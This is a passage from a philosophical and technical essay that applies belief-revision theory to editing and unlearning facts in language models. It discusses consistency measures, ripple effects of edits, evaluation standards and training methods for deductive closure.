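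This advice assumes that extra computation never removes conclusions, but with language models it can. *EngramEdit* (2026) tested eight editing methods on 3,000 questions of two to four hops, with and without written reasoning. At every number of hops, written reasoning made the EngramEdit method more accurate and three others less accurate. If users will sometimes let the model reason and sometimes demand an immediate answer, the editor has to test the edit both ways.

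The budget also includes the number of attempts. A language model normally chooses each word at random according to its probabilities, but most tests of unlearning make it take the most probable word every time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead draw k answers to the same question and count the most revealing one. If S₁, …, Sₖ are the scores of the answers, with 1 for a full disclosure, then

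leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

In one test, a small Llama model answered questions about invented authors. After unlearning with NPO, a relative of the method in the table, the model had a leak score of 0.206 for a single answer and 0.745 for the most revealing of 128 answers.

Only part of this is leftover knowledge. A model that had never trained on the facts scored 0.169 for one answer and 0.622 for 128, presumably because some answers are easy to guess. The unlearned model scored 0.037 higher than this baseline for one answer and 0.123 higher for 128. Removing a fact from a model can't make the fact harder to guess, so the fair comparison is with a model that never learned it.

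Stable assertion is therefore the wrong test for a removal. A model that names Ada's illness in one answer out of ten doesn't stably assert that she has it, but a curious user can find out by asking a few times. An addition should count p as a conclusion only if the model reaches it reliably, whereas a removal should count p if the model reaches it in any of the k answers a user could plausibly request. A claim that an edit succeeded is incomplete until the editor says which inference operator she used and how much computation and how many attempts she allowed.

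## What does it mean for an edited model to be consistent?

An edit can succeed and still leave a model contradicting itself. After an edit moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, one of Shi's models still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. AGM's Consistency postulate rules out such results by requiring a revised belief set to be consistent if the new sentence is. Hofweber and colleagues call contradictory beliefs the simplest way to violate a coherence norm. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not has to change something, although the norm may not specify what. They add that only something a norm applies to can violate it, so a person who contradicts herself is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because the norm doesn't apply to it. Even if the norm doesn't apply to language models, their users still need to know which of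 two conflicting answers to trust.

### One inconsistent belief set, many inconsistent bases

In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, a result known as explosion. Suppose an agent believes both q and ¬q, and let s be any other sentence:

1. q implies "q or s".
2. "q or s" and ¬q together imply s.

A deductively closed set that contains both q and ¬q contains every sentence in the language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is only one inconsistent belief set, the whole language. A model that contradicts itself about a single birth date would therefore have the same belief set as a model that contradicts itself on every topic. Fixing all but one of the second model's contradictions would not change its belief set.

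Bases can be inconsistent in different ways. Kuhlmann, Gessler and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of SAT-Based and ASP-Based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement*, compare two bases about the weather:

- {¬cloudy, cloudy, sunny}
- {¬cloudy ∨ ¬sunny, cloudy ∨ sunny, sunny ↔ cloudy}

In the first base the conflict is obvious and easy to fix, and "sunny" has no part in it. In the second the conflict is harder to see, because it takes all three sentences to produce it, but then none of the three is safe. Each base has exactly one minimal inconsistent subset, which is an inconsistent subset that becomes consistent if it loses any member. (These are the kernels that consolidation has to break.)

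Logicians have proposed many measures of inconsistency, and *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) describes four. One counts the minimal inconsistent subsets, and another does the same but gives less weight to large ones. The third counts the atomic sentences that would have to be both true and false, and the fourth uses the highest probability that every sentence in the base can have at once. The plain count and the count of atomic sentences are both 1 for each weather base. The second base is less inconsistent on the other two measures, because its minimal inconsistent subset has three members instead of two and its sentences can all have a probability of 2/3 at once, compared with 1/2 in the first base.

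A count can also grade edits. Take the seven sentences about Ada: her employer is Orion (p), she works in Oslo (q), Orion is in Oslo (r), Vega is in Lima (v), people work in their employer's city (w), everyone has only one employer (c), and everyone works in only one city (u). Suppose an editing method adds p′, "Ada's employer is Vega", and removes nothing. The base now has three minimal inconsistent subsets:

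- {p′, p, c}: Ada has two employers, although nobody can have more than one.
- {p′, q, v, w, u}: her job at Vega puts her in Lima, but she works only in Oslo.
- {p′, p, r, v, w, u}: her two jobs put her in two cities.

A method that also removes p leaves only the second subset, and a method that removes both p and q leaves none. The first two methods fail the Consistency postulate equally, but the count is 3 for the first and 1 for the second.

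In *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, Hunter and Konieczny (2008) score each sentence by its share in the inconsistency. A sentence gets 1/m for every minimal inconsistent subset of m members that contains it. After the edit that only adds p′, the old employer p scores 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5 and the old workplace q scores 0.2. The highest score, 0.7, goes to p′, the sentence the editor wants to keep, because the score measures how much a sentence is involved in conflicts. Hunter and Konieczny prove that this score is a Shapley value, a notion from game theory. If we add the sentences to an empty base in random order, a sentence's score is the average number of minimal inconsistent subsets that it completes when it is added.

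They give larger subsets less weight because of the lottery paradox. Someone may believe that each ticket in a lottery of n tickets will lose, and also that one of them will win. These n + 1 beliefs form a single minimal inconsistent subset. Holding them all is absurd with two or three tickets but reasonable with a million, so the blame on each belief shrinks as n grows. Similarly, a model whose thousand slightly doubtful answers can't all be true has a much smaller defect than a model that both affirms and denies that Paris is in France.

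### Why Hansson's revision still demands too much

Wassermann gives the example of a bookstore whose database lists John Smith's date of birth as 20 February 1967. An order from him then lists it as 20 February 1976. The store could keep the old date, replace it, or conclude that there are two John Smiths. Suppose that nobody decides and both dates stay. Let q be the claim that he was born in 1967. The base then contains q and, in effect, ¬q. Let r be some other fact, such as the store's address, so the base is {q, ¬q, r}.

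The agent now wants to record p, that the store has sold its last atlas. By explosion the base implies ¬p, and the only kernel for ¬p is {q, ¬q}. Under internal revision, she has to remove q or ¬q before she can add p. If she removes only one, she is left with {p, q, r} or {p, ¬q, r}. Under external revision she adds p first, but {q, ¬q} is still a kernel for ¬p, so she still has to remove at least one of her beliefs about John Smith's age to record the sale.

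If the base has several separate contradictions of this kind, she has to settle all of them. Each gives her two options, so with twenty contradictions there are over a million remainders to choose from. In theory she does this only once, because the revised base is consistent and the next revision starts from there. But nobody can find every contradiction in a language model, let alone remove them all, so each new edit would again require settling all of them. Every edit therefore fails the Consistency postulate, just as every edit fails Closure.

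The contradictions also weaken the protection Relevance gives to other beliefs. Relevance lets an agent drop a sentence only if it could have helped to imply the belief she is giving up. In an inconsistent base, q helps to imply everything, so an edit about atlases may delete John Smith's correct date of birth without violating the postulate. Only r, which belongs to no minimal inconsistent subset, is safe. Hunter and Konieczny call such sentences free.

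Local change ignores inconsistent kernels, so here nothing counts as relevant to p, and the agent adds p to get {p, q, ¬q, r}. But the agent can be sure of consistency only in the part of the base she has examined. If Wassermann's retrieval algorithm ran out of time before it reached "Vega is in Lima", the agent would accept Ada's new job and still believe that she works in Oslo.

In Graham Priest's paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't entail every sentence, so the agent can add p without revising q. But the logic also gives up an inference that an editor needs. From "Ada's employer is Orion" and "Ada's employer is not both Orion and Vega", it no longer follows that her employer isn't Vega. When the agent learns that Ada works for Vega, it finds nothing to withdraw and ends up believing that she works for both.

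A variant of this logic recovers many of the lost inferences. As *A survey of paraconsistent logics* (2011) explains, logics of this type let an agent draw all the classical consequences of the consistent part of her premises, provided those consequences are unrelated to the inconsistent part. They do this by considering only the interpretations with the fewest contradictions. The premises don't force a contradiction about Ada's employer, so the agent can again infer that it isn't Vega, while the contradiction about John Smith remains but doesn't spread. However, this logic isn't monotonic, because adding "Ada's employer is Vega" cancels the inference. The theorem that extends partial meet contraction to weak inference operators therefore doesn't cover this logic.

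*Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) uses a logic in which an agent can mark individual sentences as consistent. Contradictions don't in general entail every sentence, but a contradiction about a marked sentence does. The agent can't withdraw a marked belief, and if she revises by its negation, she ends up believing everything. An editor would therefore want to mark only sentences that will never need editing.

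Inf, which gives what a language model actually infers, does not explode either. A model that contradicts itself about a birth date doesn't then assert that the store has sold no atlases. If we use Inf instead of Cn, the base A is inconsistent only when Inf(A) contains both s and ¬s for some sentence s. An editor can then leave old contradictions alone, but a contradiction that the model doesn't infer no longer counts. Shi's model could answer "Portugal", "Lisbon" and "Rome" to three separate questions without denying any of these answers, so somebody else has to combine them to find the contradiction.

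### What edits do to neighbouring facts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured how single edits affect the facts around them. For each edit they collected related facts that should change with it and independent facts that should not. If a footballer changes clubs, for example, facts that depend on his team should change, but his nationality should stay the same. They used two measures:

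- Positive ripple rate: the share of the related facts for which the edited model gives the correct new answer.
- Negative ripple rate: the share of the independent facts that the model had right before the edit and has wrong after it.

The edits came from RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, and were made in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using five editing methods. On average, the edited models updated 62.5% of the related facts correctly and disturbed 64.7% of the independent ones. GLAME, a method that draws on a knowledge graph, did best on both measures, updating 68.2% of the related facts correctly and disturbing 54.5% of the independent ones. AlphaEdit, whose updates are designed to preserve existing knowledge, disturbed the most independent facts, at 71.2%.

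The true damage may be greater than 64.7%, because the negative ripple rate divides by all the independent facts, including those the model had wrong from the start and so couldn't lose. If GPT-J knew 80% of them, it lost about four fifths of what it knew. Faulty labels are unlikely to explain the result, since an audit of 200 edits from the same benchmark found that 96.8% of the facts labelled as independent really were. However, GPT-J is an old and fairly small model, and the study deliberately examined facts close to the edit. The disturbance was worst where the model's internal vectors for the independent facts were tightly clustered.

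In terms of belief bases, a disturbed fact can violate two postulates. If the model no longer gives the old answer, it has lost a belief that played no part in any argument against the edit, which Relevance forbids. If it has also acquired a wrong answer, it has gained a belief that was neither in the old base nor part of the edit, which Inclusion for revision (A∗p ⊆ A ∪ {p}) forbids. The negative ripple rate doesn't distinguish forgetting a footballer's nationality from replacing it with a different one. An evaluator could separate the two cases by asking the question in several forms and checking whether the model keeps giving the same new answer.

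Neither rate measures how often the model's beliefs contradict each other. When the model fails to update a related fact, the old fact may contradict the edit, as when a footballer joins an American club but still plays in the French league, or it may just be wrong. If the edit wrongly changes the footballer's nationality, that is also an error, but the new nationality need not conflict with anything else the model believes.

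Before changing the weights, Huang and colleagues' method checks whether the planned change would produce the right answers. It rejects the edit if the check fails for the edited fact or for more than one related fact. On Llama 3 8B, it rejected 3.7% of the edits. Compared with accepting every edit, this lowered reliability from 98.9 to 96.2 but raised the two scores for preserving other facts from 66.5 to 72.4 and from 57.2 to 63.8. Belief revision theorists call an operation that may reject its input non-prioritised. Almeida and Casals regard combining such operations with belief bases as a step towards a realistic theory, partly because not all incoming information is good enough to accept.

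### Old and new answers side by side

An edit often adds a new answer without removing the old one, and the prompt then determines which one appears. This happened with Gu and colleagues' model, which wrote "DC Universe" but chose "New Gods" from a list, and with Slocum and colleagues' model, which used an inverse cube law of gravity but rejected it under scrutiny. Huang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B, edited with AlphaEdit, gave the new answer 99.2% of the time on the edit itself, but only 62.6% of the time on subject aliasing, where the question refers to the subject by another name. The remaining answers were not necessarily all the old one, but the model clearly hasn't changed its view of the subject under both names.

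A model that answers "Vega" to one wording of a question about Ada's employer and "Orion" to another does not obviously contradict itself. By the standard of stable assertion, it believes neither answer, so its belief base contains nothing about her employer and therefore no contradiction about it. A model could then become more consistent by becoming more erratic. It therefore makes more sense for a test of consistency to count every answer the model gives under any tested wording, and to report separately which answers are stable.

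Some answers appear to conflict only because the question is ambiguous. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" depends on the year, so an old answer may be right if the surrounding text is set in the past. An evaluator has to specify the date before treating two answers as incompatible. If the model may be simulating several speakers, she also has to specify the speaker.

### Credences instead of a list of beliefs

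Another option is to replace the list of beliefs with the model's credences, or degrees of belief. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, such as p(¬A) = 1 − p(A). If an agent's credences in A and ¬A add up to 1.1, they are incoherent by a measurable amount, but this doesn't commit her to believing everything.

Credences can be coherent even when the list of beliefs is inconsistent, as with the writer who apologises in the preface. After an edit that replaces Ada's employer but leaves her working in Oslo, the base still contains five sentences that can't all be true, but each can coherently have a probability of 0.8.

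Full coherence still requires perfect logic, since a coherent model must assign probability 1 to every tautology and the same probability to logically equivalent sentences. A language model can't do this, just as it can't satisfy Closure, but we can measure how far it falls short.

Hase and colleagues did so with the text they had generated from Wikidata, for which they could calculate the right credences. The text contained 204 million tokens about 100,000 facts. It was deliberately noisy, so a person's place of education varied between sentences, but the correct one was always the most frequent. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on this text, and it memorised over 90% of the facts.

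Their ideal reasoner counts how often each statement occurs in the text. To find the probability of an occupation o for a person s, it considers every school e that the person might have attended:

p(o | s) = Σₑ p(o | e) · p(e | s)

Suppose that 80% of one school's graduates are architects, compared with 10% of another's, and that Ada attended the first school with probability 0.9 and otherwise the second. The probability that she is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If an edit makes it 95% probable that she attended the second school, the probability that she is an architect falls to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. The edit should change the model's best guess about her occupation, but she could still be an architect.

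A Bayesian needs to know how strong new evidence is, so each edit counted either as 1,000 new observations or as the smallest number of observations that raised the probability of the new fact to at least 0.95. Hase and colleagues made the edits by fine-tuning a small set of weights added to the model, and ran 5,000 test cases. The credence errors in the table are average distances from the ideal reasoner's probabilities, and the last four rows measure violations of the laws of probability. Each cell gives the score before and after the edit.

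| Score | All edits | Edits that should change the dependent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
| Accuracy on the dependent fact | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.97 → 0.01 |
| Credence error on the edited fact | 0.23 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Credence error on the dependent fact | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| Incoherence between a sentence and the claim that it is true | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.53 |
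| Incoherence for "not" | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.23 |
| Incoherence for "and" | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| Incoherence for "or" | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.22 |

When the edit should have changed the dependent answer, it almost never did. One edit changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates was educated to San Salvador University. In this invented world, that makes her most likely a politician, but the model did not infer this. It also completed the edited sentence with the new university but did not accept the claim that the new sentence "is true". So the old and new views coexisted here too, even though the two prompts differed by only a couple of words.

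This model erred in the opposite way from GPT-J. Its answers about other people barely changed, but its dependent answers barely changed either. When an edit corrected a fact that the model had failed to learn, accuracy on the dependent fact fell only from 1.00 to 0.97, presumably because the dependent answer was already right. Someone who checked only how well other facts survived would rate these edits much higher than those in GPT-J, even though the edits had almost none of the consequences they should have had.

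We can learn little about larger models from the rows for "not", "and" and "or". Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model never seems to have learned what these words mean, and that a larger model might do better on the whole test. They could also have chosen a different ideal reasoner. They told theirs which properties depend on which, but a Bayesian that had to learn this from the data could have reached different probabilities.

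Even where to look for an ordinary chatbot's credence is unclear. A model can express 80% confidence that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* by giving that answer a probability of 0.8, or by producing the words "*Cowboy Carter*, I am 80% sure of it" with probability 1. An edit that adjusts the probability of the title may not change the model's stated confidence.

### A standard that an evaluator can apply

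No test can establish that a language model is free of contradictions. An evaluator can, however, check whether an edit has introduced any into a limited set of answers:

1. Before the edit, she writes a list of probes. They ask about the edited fact, what follows from it, what should stay the same, and the general rules that connect these facts, each in several wordings.
2. She fixes the inference budget: the prompt, how much the model may write before it answers, and how many answers she will draw.
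3. She puts every probe to the model before and after the edit and records all the answers.
4. She looks for minimal inconsistent subsets in each set of answers.
5. The edit passes if every such subset that she finds afterwards was already there before.

If S is the set of answers before the edit, S′ the set afterwards, and MI(S) the set of minimal inconsistent subsets of S, the condition is:

MI(S′) ⊆ MI(S)

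Inf determines which answers are in S and S′, and classical logic determines whether those answers conflict. Classical logic is reasonable here because the sets are finite and the evaluator, not the model, does the checking. Revising {q, ¬q, r} by the unrelated p passes, since the only contradiction was there before the edit. If Ada's seven sentences are the answers before the edit, adding her new employer fails unless the editor also removes the belief that she works in Oslo, even if the editor removes her old employer.

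An edited model's consistency needs to be compared with the unedited model's. Hase and colleagues' edited model violated the law for "and" by 0.34 on average, but the figure was the same before the edit, so the figure alone is not evidence that the edit did damage. Both models also need to be tested with the same probes. On any measure that meets Hunter and Konieczny's conditions, adding sentences to a base never makes it less inconsistent, so an evaluator who asks more questions after the edit may find contradictions that were already there and blame the edit for them.

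Checking answers in pairs would miss all three conflicts about Ada, because each involves at least three sentences. But 1,000 answers form about 166 million groups of three, so the evaluator has to search selectively. She could, for instance, start from the names in the edit and follow connections outward, as Wassermann's retrieval does. She should also keep her probes out of the material used to make the edit. In their main benchmark comparisons, Huang and colleagues applied every method to the related and independent facts as well as to the requested edit. They suggest that testing on related facts held back from the edit would give better evidence of generalisation.

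Results should also include how much computation each edit took. In 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of no work that compared editing methods at equal computation. Most methods at the time needed no more than 20 to 40 training steps, but a method that searched the model for conflicts after every edit could need far more.

A model can pass this test by believing very little. A model that answers every probe with "I don't know" has no contradictions, and neither does an agent who discards everything except the new fact. The evaluator therefore has to report success and the negative ripple rate alongside consistency. When an edit is meant to remove an existing contradiction, it can also pass by doing nothing, so the evaluator should name the inconsistent subset that has to disappear.

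The test also misses beliefs that are out of date but don't yet conflict with anything, such as Ada's workplace if the model has never learned where Vega is. The contradiction appears only when a later edit adds Vega's location, and the probes written for that edit might not mention Ada. To catch it, the evaluator has to keep the probes from earlier edits and rerun them after each new edit.

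## What can be said for keeping closed belief sets?

Defenders of closed belief sets can say that they never meant closure to describe what a language model would say. It fails as a description of that, because no model asserts every consequence of what it believes.

### Commitments instead of beliefs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi argued in 1991 that a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, and that her performance usually falls short of her commitments. Someone who believes that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing is committed to believing that Russ's wife was born in Showing, even if it never occurs to her. On this reading, an agent who misses a consequence has failed to meet a commitment, so her failure isn't a counterexample to the theory.

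Treating a closed belief set as the model's commitments suits someone who edits the model. If Vega is in Lima and she records that Ada now works for Vega, she wants the model to answer "Lima" when asked where Ada works, whether or not it would have inferred this unaided. The irrelevant disjunctions in the set do no harm, since nobody has to store or state a commitment.

But if A is the set of beliefs the model actually has, its commitments are Cn(A), the consequences of A. When A is inconsistent, Cn(A) contains every sentence in the language, so somebody would have to choose a consistent part of A and count only the consequences of that part as commitments.

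It is also unclear whether a language model can have commitments. Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to some models and not to others. A model that has only learned to continue text has no reason to be coherent, because the text contradicts itself and a coherent model would reproduce it less faithfully. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Training for truthfulness can also give a model a reason to be coherent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

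That argument supports consistency, but Levi needs it to support closure. A model that believes the two facts about Russ and Hay, and has no view on where Russ's wife was born, believes nothing false. If truth is the only standard, the model must not deny what follows from the two facts, but it need not believe it.

Degrees of belief, or credences, give closure more support. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, who in 1998 measured how far a set of credences is from the truth. The Brier score assigns 1 to a true sentence and 0 to a false one, then adds up the squared differences between the credences and these values, so lower is better. Joyce showed that if credences break the laws of probability, some other credences obey those laws and score better whatever the facts are.

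Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that Ada works in Oslo but only 0.6 that she works in Norway. It would do better with 0.7 for both:

| Where Ada works | Score for 0.8 and 0.6 | Score for 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Elsewhere in Norway | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Outside Norway | 1.00 | 0.98 |

So a model that aims at accuracy should be at least as confident of a consequence as of the belief that implies it. It will also have a credence in that consequence, because the measure Hofweber and colleagues propose assigns one to any sentence that can be turned into a yes-or-no question. This amounts to closure for the consequences of single beliefs, but not for conclusions from many premises, where the uncertainties add up, as with the twenty independent claims.

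Hofweber and colleagues treat an edit as a change made to a model from outside. The model isn't responding to evidence, so norms about how to change one's mind don't apply to it, but the state it ends up in still has to be coherent. Among the AGM postulates, Closure and Consistency concern only the result, so on this view they could be norms for the model. Inclusion and Vacuity compare the result with what the model believed before, so they could be norms only for the editor. An edit that wiped out a thousand unrelated beliefs and left the rest coherent would therefore violate no norm that applies to the model.

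It is hard to test whether these norms have any effect on current models. When a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be failing to be coherent, or it may simply have learned the text well. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training a model on text whose coherence the researchers control, as Hase and colleagues did. They report that the model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text, and they count this largely in favour of the norms having an effect. This is weak evidence, because a model that had only learned to predict text would do the same.

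### What a selection function can copy

A set of commitments doesn't determine what an edit should change. Abe and Bob had the same commitments but different bases, and AGM could match the results of those bases only by using a different selection function for each. A defender of closure will want to know whether selection functions can always match the results of bases.

A contraction on a base A, written A−p, produces a contraction on the closed set K = Cn(A):

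K÷p = Cn(A−p)

According to a theorem in the encyclopedia, an operation on a consistent belief set comes from partial meet contraction on some finite base if and only if it satisfies eight postulates. Five of them are the AGM postulates for contraction other than Recovery: Closure, Success, Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality. The others are:

- Finitude: there is a finite set X such that, for every p, K÷p = Cn(X′) for some X′ ⊆ X. A finite stock of sentences generates every possible outcome, so n sentences allow at most 2ⁿ outcomes, even though K itself is infinite.
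- Symmetry: if, for every r, K÷r implies p if and only if it implies q, then K÷p = K÷q. When no contraction ever separates p from q, giving up either has the same result.
- Conservativity: if K÷q is not a subset of K÷p, then there is some r such that K÷p ⊆ K÷r, K÷r does not imply p, and K÷r together with K÷q does imply p. If giving up p costs the agent something that she keeps when she gives up q, then what she keeps in the second case must be able to help imply p.

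Suppose that when the agent gives up the belief that Ada works for Orion, the agent also loses the belief that the Louvre is in Paris, which survives some other contraction. Under conservativity, this can happen only if some contraction leaves the agent with a link between the two, such as "if the Louvre is in Paris, Ada works for Orion".

Contraction with an AGM selection function always satisfies Recovery, which is not on the list, so it can't reproduce every contraction on a base. In the coin example, adding "tossed" back after contraction also brings back "heads".

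Revising a closed belief set can exactly reproduce the results of revising a base. Let K∗p = Cn((A−¬p) ∪ {p}), where A is a consistent base for K. The result is closed and contains p. It is consistent if p is, because A−¬p does not imply ¬p. Everything in it is also in K+p, and if p doesn't conflict with the base, then A−¬p is just A and the result is K+p. Equivalent inputs have the same effect, by Uniformity. The operation therefore satisfies the six AGM postulates for revision, and any operation that satisfies them is a partial meet revision of K. So for every edit that replaces one fact with another, some selection function on the closed set produces exactly the beliefs that revising the base would produce. Most edits are of this kind, so I think this is the strongest formal point in favour of closed sets.

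Recovery is harmless here because the sentences it retains follow from the new belief anyway. When an agent revises by "the coin was not tossed", under AGM she keeps "if it was tossed, it landed heads", which already follows from "it was not tossed". The difference between a base and a closed set matters only when she changes her mind again. If she learns that the coin was tossed after all, an agent with a base replaces one sentence and has no opinion about heads. With a closed set, she needs a new selection function because the old one applied only to the old K. Her opinion about heads depends on that new function, which the AGM postulates don't determine.

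A base automatically carries over the guidance for the next change, whereas with a closed set somebody has to supply it again after every edit. The theorem also covers only consistent belief sets, so it doesn't apply to a model that already contradicts itself. Finally, a selection function has to choose among remainders of an infinite set, while Abe's base consists of two sentences, so the easiest way to specify the function will often be to write down the base.

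Attempts to avoid Recovery on closed sets without a base have had odd results. According to the encyclopedia, severe withdrawal, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied, is arguably the most plausible. The agent ranks her beliefs by how reluctant she is to lose them, and when she gives up p, she keeps only those that rank above p. Of any two beliefs, at least one does not rank above the other, so she loses it when she gives the other up. For example, a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* can't give up the higher-ranked belief without losing the other, and if the two are tied, she loses both by giving up either. An editor who followed this policy would constantly violate locality by removing unrelated beliefs.

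### One sentence or two

Closed sets have a clearer advantage when an evaluator has to work out a model's base from its answers. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, use the example of a party that Alice (a) and Bob (b) both attended. Suppose a language model stably asserts that Alice was there, that Bob was there, that both were, and that either both were or neither was. An editor now wants it to believe that Alice wasn't there. What it should then believe about Bob depends on which of its answers the evaluator put in the base:

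| Base | Belief about Bob after the edit |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | He was there |
| {a∧b} | None |
| {a, a↔b} | He was not there |
| {a, b, a∧b, a↔b} | Any of these, depending on what the agent gives up |

The four bases have the same consequences, and the model agrees to every sentence in them, so the verdict on the edit depends on which questions the evaluator asks. Asking more questions doesn't help. In the last base, b and a↔b together imply a, so an agent that gives up a must also give up at least one of them, and the base doesn't determine which. As the list of answers grows, it gets closer to a closed set, and the evaluator again faces the choices that the base was supposed to settle. A closed set is the same in all four cases, so the evaluator can see that she still has a choice to make.

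Delgrande and Jin, like Fermé and Hansson, treat {a, b} and {a∧b} differently, but they keep belief sets closed and represent the difference in the agent's epistemic state. This state includes her belief set and a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. When she learns a sentence, she comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where that sentence holds.

Delgrande and Jin address a flaw in the leading theories of repeated revision. If an agent with no earlier views learns a∧b (Alice and Bob both came) and then ¬a (Alice stayed at home), in those theories she also stops believing that Bob came. This is because when a second input contradicts the first, her beliefs end up as if she had never received the first. Delgrande and Jin let her revise by a set of sentences. Revising by {a, b} gives her the same belief set as revising by {a∧b}, but she now ranks worlds where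 only Bob came as more plausible than worlds where neither came. When she then learns ¬a, she still believes that Bob came, unless she has a reason to link the two, such as believing they are a couple.

On this approach, the division into items reflects how the information arrived rather than how somebody later wrote it down. Editors can record this for their own edits, since they know whether they made one edit or two, but nobody has such a record for what a model learned in pretraining. An evaluator who uses a closed set doesn't have to invent a record to describe the model's beliefs. She only postpones the problem, though, because she needs a selection function or a ranking to say what an edit should do.

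### Training a model towards closure

If a model ought to believe the consequences of its beliefs, one can try to train it to do so. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) sets two goals for a model. It should be coherent, so that any two statements it assigns high probability are compatible, and complete, so that if it assigns high probability to P and P implies Q, it also assigns high probability to Q. The paper describes the two together as closure under deduction, but this completeness covers only inferences from a single premise. This is the part of closure that the accuracy argument supports, and it avoids the problem with long conjunctions.

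The method has four steps:

1. Collect seed statements. They can be new facts for an edit, text from a trusted source, or claims the model itself has produced.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that each seed implies and statements that it contradicts.
3. Label the seed and the generated statements true or false. Among the labellings that respect the implications and contradictions, choose the one with the highest product of the model's own probabilities.
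4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the model has claimed that country music comes from the United Kingdom. It gives this claim, the seed, a probability of 0.6, and gives a statement that contradicts it a probability of 0.9. Accepting the seed and rejecting the other statement scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The reverse scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the seed is rejected. In an edit, however, the seed counts as true from the start, and step 3 only discards generated statements that are inconsistent with it.

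Akyürek and colleagues used Llama 2 7B. On counterfactual edits from MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, accuracy after ten edits was 0.7% with ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts and 20.0% with training on their implications. It rose to 41.7% when the model first wrote down related facts and combined them with the new one, which adds consequences that follow from more than one premise. After a thousand edits, the best version's accuracy was 15.4%. On reversals, a model trained on who a celebrity's mother is could name that woman's child 48.3% of the time, up from 2.2%, but the gains for invented people and their descriptions were much smaller. The training covered the implications of the new facts but not the implications of those implications.

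These tests can't detect one drawback of training on consequences. It turns derived beliefs into stored ones, so "Ada works in Lima" could remain after her job at Vega ends, just as "Ada works in Oslo" remained after her job at Orion ended.

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, also wrote consequences into the model, but derived them with explicit rules. They searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often point to the same entity as a single relation. For instance, the country that contains a person's city of birth is often the person's country of nationality. The search gave 3,120 candidate rules, and a language model judged which hold generally. When an edit changes someone's father, a rule suggests that the mother is now the new father's spouse. The system queries the model for the spouse's name and edits in the new father and mother together.

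Dong and colleagues mined rules for the relations in the benchmark and stored the conclusions. With the editing method MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised the score for facts that follow logically from an edit from 18.6% to 58.7%. Some of that gain is probably recall of the stored conclusions. The score for combining the new fact with others rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%, although it rose more with ordinary fine-tuning.

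Dong and colleagues also noticed that the benchmark takes its intermediate facts from Wikidata. If a model places a university in the wrong city, it can reason correctly about a graduate of that university and still be marked wrong. They made versions of the test that either use the model's own intermediate beliefs or state the missing fact in the prompt. The first approach comes close to Levi's standard, since it judges the model by what follows from its own beliefs.

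Rules don't always determine what else an edit should change. Siblings have the same father, so an edit that makes Carol the sister of Alice could change either one's father to match the other's. Either resulting belief set can be closed and consistent. ChainEdit can represent both options, but a person or another system has to choose.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) designed *PropMEND* to make edits spread to their consequences without anyone writing those consequences out. Training on a sentence normally changes the weights in the direction given by a gradient. PropMEND first passes that gradient through a second network, which alters it. The second network is trained on many practice edits, and after each one it is adjusted so that the edited model would better answer questions about the edit's consequences.

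On questions whose answers did not appear in the new fact, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 22.4% with PropMEND and 12.7% with the next best editing method. The model also scored 22.4% when the fact was simply put in the prompt, partly because it lacked many of the other facts it needed. A second test therefore used well-known entities and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. PropMEND scored 64.0% when the entities and relations had appeared in its practice edits, but 17.7% when neither had. When PropMEND's editing network was made about twenty times as large and trained on 30,000 practice edits instead of 4,000, the score on familiar cases rose to 98.5%, but the score on unfamiliar cases barely changed, at 17.8%. The network had learned to spread edits along familiar relations but had not learned a general rule for drawing consequences. With the new fact in the prompt instead, the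 model scored 51.9% on the unfamiliar cases.

By 2026, the best results came from planning an edit's consequences and the protection of other facts together. Huang and colleagues' method chooses target vectors for the edited fact and related facts as a group before changing any weights. One penalty keeps the targets close when the model looks up the facts in similar ways, and another limits side effects on facts that should stay the same. On Llama 3 8B, the method scored 72.1% for logical consequences and 58.2% for combining facts, compared with 62.7% and 47.5% for AlphaEdit with ChainEdit's rules. Removing the first penalty lowered the score for logical consequences to 61.2%, and removing the second lowered the two scores for preserving other facts by 16 and 19 points.

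Shi's LEGIBLE, also from 2026, makes the new fact itself usable as a premise, so an editor has no list of conclusions to keep up to date. That seems the better way to approach closure for an editor who expects to make further changes.

### Training itself as belief change

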